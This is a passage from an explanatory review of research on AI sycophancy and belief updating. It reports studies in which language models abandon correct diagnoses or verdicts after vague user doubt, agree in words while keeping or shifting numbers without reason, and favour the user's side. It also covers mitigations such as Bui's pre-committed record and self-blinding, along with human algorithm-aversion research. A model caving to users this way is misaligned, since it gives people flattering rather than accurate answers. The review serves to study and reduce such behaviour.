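Vague doubt changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, and for eight of the nine models it was more disruptive than a specific wrong suggestion. This is probably because a model can check a named disease against the symptoms and reject it, whereas vague doubt names no disease to check, so the model looks for another answer. The request for a new list after every turn might also have encouraged changes, although most models usually kept their first choice when the same request followed friendly questions.

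MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training, held its diagnoses much better. Mistral changed its diagnosis often, and did so as much after friendly questions as after a wrong suggestion. Without the friendly patient for comparison, the objection would have appeared to cause that instability.

A model's stated confidence poorly predicted whether it would keep its diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 42% of the diagnoses it had rated five out of five when the patient expressed vague doubt, compared with 7% after friendly questions. The models rated nearly all their leading diagnoses four or five, so the ratings did little to distinguish between them. For six of the open models, the researchers also measured certainty from the models' internal probabilities. After vague doubt, these models abandoned 46% of the diagnoses they were most certain of and 75% of those they were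 least certain of.

On the exam-style cases, when the patient suggested the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it from a wrong one in 6.7% of conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 51.9%. Claude had fewer mistakes to correct, but it still corrected only about 17% of them, compared with 73% for Llama. However, Llama was only 4.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the right diagnosis than a close wrong one, which shows that it weighed the suggestions poorly.

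Claude's firmness may have made it miss some useful hints, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also documents this kind of trade-off. The patient gave no evidence, so keeping a wrong diagnosis here is not clearly a missed correction. But the case already contained the relevant facts, and rechecking them might have shown that the patient was right.

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, and the two commercial models were free versions rather than their makers' strongest. Real patients would also use less medical language. These limitations affect the comparison between vague doubt and friendly questions less, because both patients faced the same models and cases.

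### Escalating objections

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, made the objections stronger over four turns. The user began with mild confusion, repeated the objection or added a misconception, offered a personal anecdote and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted. On 897 diagnostic cases, the share of original diagnoses that survived was:

| Model | After mild confusion | After all four objections |
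|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 5% |

Claude models were the least steady in Kim and colleagues' study, but a later Claude model was the steadiest in Manoranjan and colleagues' study. A developer's reputation for firm or yielding models may therefore not apply to its next release. The studies' methods also differed. Kim and colleagues told every model to be "consistent" before the objections began, which probably helped some of them keep their original answers, and they limited the length of the Claude models' answers.

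The models also had to judge whether the findings in 1,000 research abstracts supported a claim, answering only "yes", "no" or "maybe". Nearly every model resisted challenges less well than it had on the diagnoses. GPT-5 gave up 88% of its right answers but only 68% of its wrong ones. All the OpenAI and Google models were more likely to keep a wrong answer than a right one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to keep a right one. Part of the explanation may be that the OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, since a user can't easily contradict such a noncommittal answer.

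### Whether probabilities move by the right amount

Most of this evidence concerns multiple-choice answers or named diagnoses, so it is little help in understanding smaller shifts in a probability, such as from 30% to 45%. Tests that measure changes in the probability itself have had less consistent results.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with news stories, giving 1,613 pairs. Each model gave one forecast as of the day the question opened and another after seeing the news. The researchers compared each model's revision with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. They concluded that models often revised their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough.

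The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing. When the researchers asked only which way the forecast should move, the best match rate rose to 49%. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't make small revisions. The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the chosen story. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

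Yuan and colleagues also told the models what the human forecasters currently thought, but this produced no measurable improvement. The model that had matched the crowd 35% of the time did so 31% of the time when given the human forecast. A model may therefore make no use of a good crowd forecast that a user cites, which is the opposite of the problem faced by the patient who expresses vague doubt. Giving the models every earlier news story as well as the latest one didn't help either.

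*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. In all 15 set-ups, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 set-ups, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the new information began with "Someone said that" than when it was presented as something the model had learned. It seems sensible to give hearsay less weight, but the hearsay wording also made many of the models more likely to move the wrong way. There were no true probabilities to compare with, so Jhang does not say whether the models moved too much or too little.

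Elsewhere, the answer depends on the task:

- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds that models searching for good experimental conditions overreact to new data instead of clinging to their earlier beliefs.
- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the older Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little later on.
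- *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) concerns financial advice. One answer about attitude to risk is a noisy measure of what a person can tolerate, so it should have only a limited effect. It changed the recommended share of stocks 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the authors' benchmark allowed.

None of these tests involves a user who disputes an estimate. The closest is *Pander Score*, which varied the user's apparent belief in 349 propositions without adding evidence. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), multiplied by 100. At a score of 20, the model's expressed belief shifts about a fifth as far as the user's.

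To see what the scores mean for the shipment, suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that it will be late when the user seems to believe 30%. The table shows roughly what the model's estimate would be if the user seemed to believe 70% instead.

| Model | Score in conversation | New estimate | Score when given a task | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 30% | 19 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 33% | 18 | 37% |
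| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 36% | 65 | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 41% | 70 | 58% |

At least in conversation, these shifts are much smaller than the reversals in the medical studies. But the user sent only one message and did not object to anything. A model that ignored all evidence would also score well, as the paper acknowledges.

All 18 models in the study scored higher when the user set a task that assumed the belief was true. A manufacturer who asks "Is this shipment likely to be late?" may therefore get a more independent answer than one who writes "This shipment is going to be late, so draft an email to our customers." The second manufacturer has not asked for an estimate, so the advisor may accept the premise without checking it.

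### Signs to look for in a transcript

The clearest warning sign is an estimate that changes without a new reason. If the advisor goes from 30% to 50% after the user says "nearer 70%", something should explain the change, such as a new fact, a mistake in the earlier calculation or evidence that this user is usually right. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) similarly distinguishes revising for new evidence or a compelling argument from revising because the user sounds certain.

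An observer who can rerun the conversation should try replacing the user's objection with a neutral follow-up question, because some answers change even without an objection. They should also try the opposite objection. If the advisor lowers its estimate to 20% when the user says "nearer 10%" and raises it to 50% when the user says "nearer 70%", it is following the user.

The reason a model changes its estimate matters more than the size of the change. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that gave a 98% chance of a price reaching $188 after it found a reported high of $189.33. It then checked which evidence counted under the question's rules, and its estimate eventually fell to 45%. Someone who saw only the two numbers would think the agent had caved. The forecasts in that study generally improved from the first estimate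 to the last, though not at every step.

An apology that comes before any checking is another bad sign. If the advisor writes "You're right, I apologise" and only then reopens the delivery log, it has conceded before finding out whether the user is right. Polite phrases alone are weak evidence, because Kim and colleagues found "You're absolutely right" and similar phrases in the replies of firm and yielding models alike. The words that followed seemed to matter more, although the researchers only observed this pattern and did not test it. Gemini models tended to continue with "but" and a defence of their answer, while Claude models tended to continue with "and" and more support for the user's view. A better reply might be, "Yes, this carrier was late last month, but my 30% already includes that delivery."

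Sometimes the advisor switches to an answer that neither side had proposed. When the patient believed a wrong diagnosis that was close to the correct one, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7%. In the remaining conversations where it changed its answer, about 26% of the total, it moved to a different diagnosis, so counting only agreement with the patient would miss most of the changes. With numerical estimates, the new answer is often a compromise, such as 50% when one side said 30% and the other said 70%. A compromise isn't always wrong, but an observer should check whether a calculation supports it.

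Finally, the advisor may agree in words but leave the number unchanged. An advisor that says "Good point about the strike, I've taken that into account" should not then repeat its 30% estimate, unless the estimate already included the strike and the advisor says so. It may also repeat 30% but add that the user is right to expect a delay. *Pander Score* measures the belief that a reply conveys in ordinary language because a model's stated probability may not match the rest of what it writes. One can check for a mismatch by covering the number and asking what the manufacturer would do after reading the words alone. If the words would persuade them to buy the £5,000 standby parts, which are worth buying only if the chance of a delay is above 50%, the advisor has conceded even though its estimate is still 30%.

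## Recording the reasons for an estimate before reading the objection

To apply the odds rule, the advisor has to keep its old estimate separate from whatever the objection adds. Suppose it says 30%, the user replies "nearer 70%", and a bare objection from this user warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The estimate should rise to 39%. But if the advisor rereads the delivery log with the objection in mind, decides it should have said 40%, and then applies the ratio, it will count the objection twice and reach 50%.

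Language models seem to make this kind of mistake. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Nghi Bui of Google had five Gemini models judge whether pieces of code met their requirements, before and after a user complained without naming a fault. The models' confidence that a requirement was met fell about as much when the code met it as when it didn't. The models also reversed 12.2% of their correct verdicts that a requirement was met.

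Bui compares this with hindsight bias. People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to recall how strong the evidence looked beforehand. In *Thinking in Bets*, Annie Duke recommends writing down what you believe, why, and how sure you are before you learn the outcome.

### The Thinking-in-Bets method

Bui's method treats the user's reply as the outcome:

1. Before seeing the reply, the model privately lists three to ten claims that its work depends on. It gives each a probability of being correct and notes the evidence, such as a passed test, or writes "none (guess)".
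2. It also lists the options it has rejected and why, so that it doesn't go back to them without new evidence.
3. When the reply arrives, the software shows the model its list again. The model works out which claims the reply concerns and leaves the others alone.
4. It then responds according to its confidence in the claim and how specific the objection is.

| Confidence in the claim | Vague objection | Specific objection |
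|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask what is wrong | Check the reported fault, and change the work only if there is an error |
| Below 50% | Ask one question if several weak claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and keep the rest |

The method requires no training but adds a model call to every turn. With it, the models reversed only one of 6,130 correct verdicts on the code.

The model needs the response rules as well as the list of reasons. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models acting as judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they gave a firm verdict on a claim with conflicting evidence, they had often already listed the evidence against it.

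### A record for a numerical estimate

Bui's models were mostly defending work that was either right or wrong. An estimate of 30% needs a slightly different record, because a low probability of lateness is not low confidence. The advisor may be very sure that 30% is the right figure. Its confidence ratings should therefore apply to the steps behind the number. Suppose it reached 30% like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Confidence | Source or check |
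|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The container reaches the factory after Friday | 95% | User's first message |
| Base rate | 60 of this carrier's last 200 deliveries were late (30%) | 98% | Delivery log to the end of October, counted twice |
| Adjustment for the route | Four of six were late on this route, and counting the general record as ten shipments gives 44% | 60% | Log, but the weight of ten is a judgement |
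| Adjustment for departure | The ship left on time, as it did for 27 of the 60 late deliveries and 112 of the 140 punctual ones, which lowers 44% to 30% | 95% | Carrier's tracking page and the log |
| Port | No strike or storm is affecting it | 85% | Unchecked |
| Range | 22% to 43% | | Counts the general record as 50 shipments or as two |
| What would change the number | A strike, a storm, or the ship not docking by Thursday night | | |

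An advisor can reasonably treat a recorded reason as weak if nobody has checked it, even if it is more than 50% confident in that reason. An advisor that thought trouble at the port was more likely than not should already have raised its estimate.

If the user says "Your log includes another carrier", the objection concerns a line the advisor has checked. The advisor should reopen the log, and should recalculate only if the user is right. If the user says that the dockworkers have voted to strike, the objection concerns the unchecked line about the port. The advisor should look up the vote and, if the report is true, raise the estimate to 63% and leave the other lines unchanged. If the user says only "that's too low", the advisor should ask which part looks wrong. It can still apply the ratio of 1.5 if this user's past objections justify it.

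Confidence ratings for separate steps also seem more accurate than a rating for the whole. The models' Brier scores were much better when they rated only the requirement a reviewer had challenged than when they rated an entire piece of code, which could fail because of one overlooked case.

A record can help even if nobody objects. In another test, four models drafted an answer to each hard exam question, listed the claims it depended on and rechecked the least certain one. This raised their accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points and reduced the Brier score of their stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.23, although the Brier scores were still poor.

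### The report-review experiment

To find out whether the timing of the record mattered, Bui gave each of the five models 20 completed reports or calculations. Fifteen were sound, and the simulated user criticised them mistakenly. The other five had a real flaw, which the user pointed out. In a separate set of runs, Bui compared the full method with simpler instructions. This table combines the results for all five models:

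| Runs | Method | Sound reports spoiled (of 75) | Flawed reports fixed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | No record | 41 (54.7%) | 24 (96%) |
| Main | Record written after the objection | 34 (45.3%) | 24 (96%) |
| Main | Record written first, without confidence numbers | 32 (42.7%) | 23 (92%) |
| Main | Full record written first | 9 (12.0%) | 23 (92%) |
| Separate | No record | 35 (46.7%) | 24 (96%) |
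| Separate | "Stand firm unless there is new evidence" | 4 (5.3%) | 21 (84%) |
| Separate | Strongest stubbornness prompt | 1 (1.3%) | 23 (92%) |
| Separate | Full record written first | 0 (0%) | 19 (76%) |

The numbers of fixed reports in the separate runs follow from how many reports passed after the review.

In the main runs, writing the same record after the objection produced less than a quarter of the improvement that came from writing it before. Bui's explanation is that a model that has read the objection writes a weaker record that agrees with it. Under the rules, the model must then change any claim it has just rated below 50%.

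The method did less well in the separate runs. A simple instruction to stand firm protected nearly as many sound reports as the record did, and the models with the record fixed the fewest flawed reports. There were only five flawed reports, each given to five models, so the drop from 96% to 92% and the drop to 76% are only rough measures of how many corrections the method prevents.

The benefit also depended on the model. Without a record, Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled all 15 of its sound reports in the main runs, while the newer Gemini 4.0 Argon spoiled none. With a record, Argon spoiled one.

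### Compared with stubbornness prompts

A single instruction works well on reports, but a record may still be useful because telling a model to resist criticism can also make it reject valid corrections. Bui tested this on 476 hard exam questions, using four prompts that told the models, with increasing force, to resist criticism. Half of the user's hints challenged a correct answer and half identified a real mistake. As the prompts became stronger, the models resisted more of the mistaken hints but also accepted fewer of the valid ones.

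Bui scored each method by averaging the share of mistaken hints resisted and the share of valid hints accepted. The record scored 0.9 to 2.4 points higher than the strongest stubbornness prompt on three of the four models tested, and they tied on the fourth. When the user objected without giving a hint, the stubbornness prompt did better than the record on two of the four models.

The difference was larger when the work was unfinished. In a small coding test, a simulated user reported bugs while Gemini 3.5 Flash was still writing the code. When the model had an instruction to stand firm, it left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports. When it had a record of its reasons instead, it attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports. It also attempted a fix after all 14 valid reports when it had neither the instruction nor the record.

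But recording reasons first can also make a model less likely to accept good corrections. In Bui's test on Fanous and colleagues' SycEval questions, it reduced false reversals by 4 to 9 percentage points on the five models, but the published scores imply that it also reduced acceptance of good corrections by 6 to 18 points on all five. Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance rate fell from about 64% to 46%. Whether recording first is worthwhile depends on how often users are right and how much harm each kind of error does. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern about efforts to reduce sycophancy in general.

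### When a record protects a mistake

The method did the most harm on financial analysis questions, where the models' first calculations were often wrong and more than 70% of the user's replies contained a helpful hint. When the four Flash models recorded their reasons before reading the reply, the share of questions they eventually got right fell from 66–74% to 20–52%. Argon, whose first calculations were much better, fell only from 86% to 84%. Writing the record after the hint made little difference to the results of the three Flash models tested this way. An early record preserves the advisor's first judgement, so it is only useful if that judgement was reasonably good.

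A rigid confidence threshold causes a similar problem. When Bui made the models keep every claim they had rated at 75% confidence or more, whatever the user said, they did no better at telling good criticism from bad than a model that ignored all criticism.

A model can also record a complaint as evidence against its own work. In one coding session, the model had met all six of the user's goals and rightly kept its work after a vague complaint. But in its next record, it wrote that the work needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. When the user complained again, the model rewrote the code, and it no longer met five of the six goals. An advisor should therefore record "the user thinks 30% is too low, no reason given" separately from the evidence about the shipment.

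All of these results come from Gemini models and simulated users. The simulated users' mistaken criticism was usually one brief objection, but real users often mix good and bad points in one message. For example, a manufacturer might correctly report the strike vote but wrongly insist that this carrier is always late.

### Asking a copy that has not seen the user's view

Sometimes the advisor can't record its reasons before seeing the user's estimate, because the user opens with "I think there's a 70% chance it'll be late. What do you think?" Telling the advisor to disregard the 70% is unlikely to remove its influence on the advisor's estimate.

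Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about cleaning. Each prompt included both sides' full accounts, and the researchers swapped which one they labelled as the user's. On average, the label raised GPT-4.1's support for a position by 9.3 in log-odds, enough to turn a 1% chance of siding with it into 99%. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected, and the label lowered its support by 5.9, enough to turn 95% into 5%. Qwen strongly favoured the user whatever the instruction.

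Models are also bad at answering as if they lacked information they have. In a related test on decisions such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor compared GPT-4.1's answers when the prompt included the person's race and gender with its answers when the prompt left them out. The answers differed by 3.9 in log-odds on average. When the prompt included race and gender but asked the model to answer as if those details had been left out, the difference grew to 9.2.

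The proposed solution, self-blinding, is to ask a fresh copy of the model. For the disputes, the copy received "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side" and wasn't told which was the user's. The original model then received the copy's answer before giving its own. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%, which made both models much less sycophantic than any of the instructions had. Some bias remained, since GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it did not.

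Both models are now old. The disputes had no verified answers, so the experiment measured favouritism rather than accuracy. The models rarely consulted a copy on their own initiative, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. An advisor's software should therefore consult the copy automatically.

For the shipment, the copy should receive the question, the delivery log and any new facts, such as the strike vote, but not the user's 70% or the advisor's 30%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing model judges an earlier evaluation reduced their corrections by 47.9%. In a test with numerical scores, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier evaluation's influence on GPT-4.1.

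Hiding the user's number also hides whatever evidence it contains. If the user is the freight agent with twenty years' experience, the advisor should then use the odds rule to add that evidence to its estimate. It also shouldn't treat the copy's agreement as independent confirmation, because the copy is the same model and tends to make the same mistakes.

### Updating the record as evidence arrives

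An advisor that searches for news several times before giving an estimate should update its record as it learns more. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that does this, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. After each search, a language model updates a short summary containing its probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, and explains why the probability has changed.

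Murphy tested the summary on 400 ForecastBench questions by comparing the system with a version that had the same search tools but kept no summary. On ForecastBench's index, the summary added 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but had no clear effect with GPT-5.4. Most of Pro's gain came on market questions, where the improvement was equivalent to lowering the Brier score from 0.045 to 0.025.

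In one example, the system forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It ran five times. In one run, its estimate dropped from 50% to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 65% after it read about President Trump's order and a change on Google Maps. That run ended at 28%, after the system noted that WorldAtlas used static map images, which take years to update. The site did not make the change in time. The other four runs missed the point about static maps, and the average forecast was 57%.

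Murphy also tried a version closer to the odds rule. The model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a formula used the two ratings as a likelihood ratio. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on the index, compared with 70.4 when the model judged the new probability itself. That version also had to shrink the ratios so much that a ratio of 4 counted as about 1.6. Search results often repeat the same news, so an advisor should be wary of multiplying guessed ratios together.

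Murphy's results suggest that, with some models, a running summary improves the original estimate. They don't show that it helps a model keep that estimate under pressure, because no user argued with the system.

### A short procedure

1. Before giving the estimate, write down the event, base rate, adjustments, sources, range and what would change the number. Mark anything unchecked.
2. Recheck the least certain line that could change the user's decision.
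3. Lock the record before reading the reply. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) does something similar with model judges, who can't edit their notes on the evidence once they start scoring.
4. If the objection is specific, check the line it concerns and recalculate. If it is vague, ask one question, and move the estimate only as far as this user's past objections justify.
5. If the user gave a number first, ask a fresh copy that has the same facts but has seen neither side's figure.
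6. Add any new evidence to the record with its source and date, and list objections separately.

The advisor should skip the record if it has no solid reasons to put in it. If it guessed that a hall needs 120 litres of paint without knowing the hall's size, a record would only make the guess harder to give up, so the advisor should ask for the measurements.

The advisor should usually also finish its main checks before writing the record. When simulated users gave a mix of good and bad criticism during unfinished coding work, the four Flash models completed 35 of 80 tasks without a record and 22 with one written every turn. Bui then tried writing the record only when a quick check put the model's confidence in its work below 90%. This used 85% fewer tokens (units of text) on records, and the models completed 29 tasks. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, it raised the number of valid bug reports that led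 to a fix from 12 of 23 to 17 of 23, but the other three models did not benefit consistently.

Finally, the extra model call may not be worthwhile when the estimate is low-stakes and easy to correct, such as how much paint a garden shed needs. It may also not be worthwhile for a model that already keeps its sound estimates when they are wrongly criticized, as Argon did with the reports.

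## Why people reject accurate advice and when they use it

An advisor that has checked its log and kept its 30% estimate may still fail to convince the manufacturer. People discount advice from almost everyone, so the manufacturer's disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate is wrong or that the manufacturer is prejudiced against machines.

### Weight on advice

Researchers usually measure the use of advice in three steps. A person gives a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is

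(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the manufacturer first estimates 70%, hears the advisor's estimate of 30% and settles on 58%. They have moved 12 of the 40 points towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 30%. The weight would be 0% if they ignored the advice and 100% if they adopted it. If they moved away from the advice, from 70% to 75%, the weight would be negative, which researchers often count as zero.

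*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards advice. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move halfway. The paper cites Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), among others, for the finding that people regularly give other people's advice too little weight. One explanation is that people are too confident in their own judgement compared with other people's.

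Giving advice too little weight increases error only slightly when the user and the advisor are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and typically the same size, giving the advice a 30% weight leaves an error only about 8% larger than averaging the two estimates would. The increase is much larger when the advisor is more accurate. In the earlier paint example, the user's errors had a standard deviation of 30 litres and the advisor's 10, so the user should have given the advisor's figure a 90% weight. A 30% weight would raise the standard deviation of the user's final error from 9.5 litres to 21.

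A manufacturer who moves from 70% to 58% may therefore be treating the AI as they would a colleague. An experiment can show that people resist algorithms in particular only if it compares advice from an algorithm with advice from a person.

### Losing trust after a visible error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people chose between human predictions and those of a more accurate statistical model. In the first, 361 people and the model used the same facts, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well business school students had done compared with their classmates.

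1. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results. A second group made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, a third saw both sets of predictions, and a fourth skipped this stage.
2. Everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.
3. They then predicted those ten results, and each prediction they had chosen to rely on earned $1 if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

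In the paid round, the model was wrong by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same happened when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

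The effect of seeing the model's results was not always large. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results, and 55% chose it if they had.

Some loss of confidence was also reasonable. Before seeing any results, people in that experiment expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer to the truth, but they were wrong to turn to an even less accurate forecaster.

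Participants generally thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That may be why they forgave human errors more easily, but Dietvorst and colleagues asked these questions only to explore possible causes.

An advisor that gives accurate probabilities will soon appear to be wrong. If it correctly gives each of five independent shipments a 30% chance of being late, there is an 83% chance that at least one will be late. A manufacturer who remembers "30%" as "it'll be on time" will probably conclude before the fifth shipment arrives that the advisor was wrong.

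### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference when people had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. They gave everyone the same advice but told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The table shows the average weight that participants gave to the advice:

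| Task | Advice said to come from people | Advice said to come from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 30% | 45% |
| A song's place in the charts | 21% | 37% |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 26% | 38% |
| The man's weight, with advice from one person or an algorithm | 35% | 50% |

The researchers call this "algorithm appreciation". When 119 academics predicted the results of the dating experiment, they expected the opposite, that people would give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice.

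People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, one group received a guess from a randomly chosen person and another received an algorithm's estimate based on guesses from 314 people. The first group should have given the advice a weight of about 50%, and the second should have given it nearly 100%. The actual weights were 24% and 34%, so people used the algorithm's advice more but fell much further short of the weight it deserved.

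### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest difference between the two papers is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments either preferred the model or had no clear preference before they saw any results. The two papers are consistent because they describe people's attitudes before and after they see an algorithm's errors.

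People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when doing so means giving up their own judgement. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, and 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. A manufacturer who has already said 70% would be giving up their own estimate, so surveys about whether people trust AI more than strangers are a poor guide to what the manufacturer will do.

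Expertise can reduce the use of advice from any source. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave less weight to both human and algorithmic advice. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But this comparison used only three forecasting questions, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that happened. The result suggests that experts may discount useful advice, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy they usually lose by doing so.

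The kind of task matters too. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. That may be sensible if a friend knows your taste. Participants in the song experiment instead estimated a song's place in the charts, which can be checked. Estimates of late containers and litres of paint can be checked too, so people's reluctance to let software choose their films is weak evidence of how they will treat such estimates.

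### The effect of a little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey next tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its answers. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted students' results on a mathematics test. They learned that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change its predictions, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

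A third experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change:

| Permitted change to each prediction | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People found being able to change a prediction by 2 percentiles almost as attractive as being able to change it by 10. They could hardly have expected a 2-percentile change to correct a model whose typical error was 17.5 percentiles, so they seem to have valued having some say in the result.

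Being able to adjust the model's predictions also made people more willing to rely on it later. In a fourth experiment, the researchers made some participants use the model's predictions unchanged and let others adjust them. After seeing how they had done, 12% of the first group chose to rely on the model alone for the next round, compared with 30% of the second. The second group was also more satisfied with the process and lost less confidence in the model after learning about its errors.

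An advisor could offer similar control by keeping its estimate separate from the figure the user plans with. It might record 30% as its own estimate and 40% as the manufacturer's planning figure. The manufacturer can then plan more cautiously without the advisor misstating its own estimate. The experiments did not test keeping two figures, so users might find this less satisfying than changing the advisor's own number.

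A strict limit on changes would be a mistake when users may have private information. A limit of 2 or even 10 points would rule out the increase from 30% to 63% that the strike vote justified. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large changes can help in such cases.

### Admitting uncertainty and declining to answer

Telling people an estimate's average error may make them less willing to use it. On the airline task, 66% of Logg and colleagues' participants, who were not told the algorithm's average error, chose it over their own judgement. In the 2018 paper's version, people were told that the model was wrong by 4.3 ranks on average, and 47% chose it when they could not change its answers. The experiments differed in other ways, including how many predictions the choice covered, so the stated error may not explain the gap.

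Even if it does, hiding the error would be a poor solution, because the user will eventually see some misses. Stating uncertainty can also keep people from trusting an AI too much. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research by Kim and colleagues (not the Kim who tested medical objections), which found that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance when people look up information.

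One experiment tested what happens when an AI sometimes gives no advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice when it judged this useful, and saw "No advice available" on two of decisions 3 to 6. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended an option the participant had not chosen.

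| Participants | Accepted later advice when the AI had always advised | Accepted later advice when it had sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially skilled (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Sometimes declining to advise seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. Early on, the two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates when their first answers were wrong, 56.7% and 60.6%. Later, the rate fell to 41.4% among experts who always received advice, but was 67.2% among those who did not always receive it. The small drop for everyone else could easily be due to chance.

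Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constantly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement tired the experts. Experts whose AI sometimes declined to give advice did report less mental effort. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance, so most of the increase has some other cause.

People's belief in their own skill predicted how they responded, but their actual accuracy did not. An advisor working with a confident freight agent might therefore do better to comment only on shipments where it has something to add. It should not withhold advice at random, as the researchers did to study the effect, because that would deprive users of good estimates and mislead them about the reason. When it declines to comment, it can give the real reason, such as "I have no deliveries through this port to compare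 with."

### When the advisor is too agreeable

People may also prefer an advisor that serves them worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two 2025 studies. Rathje and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic responses as better and were more willing to use them again, although brief conversations with sycophantic AI had made them more extreme and more certain in their attitudes. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

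Batista and Griffiths did not measure preference themselves. They tested whether an AI's choice of examples helps people find the truth. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants proposed a rule, said how sure they were and received another example from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the AI chose the examples:

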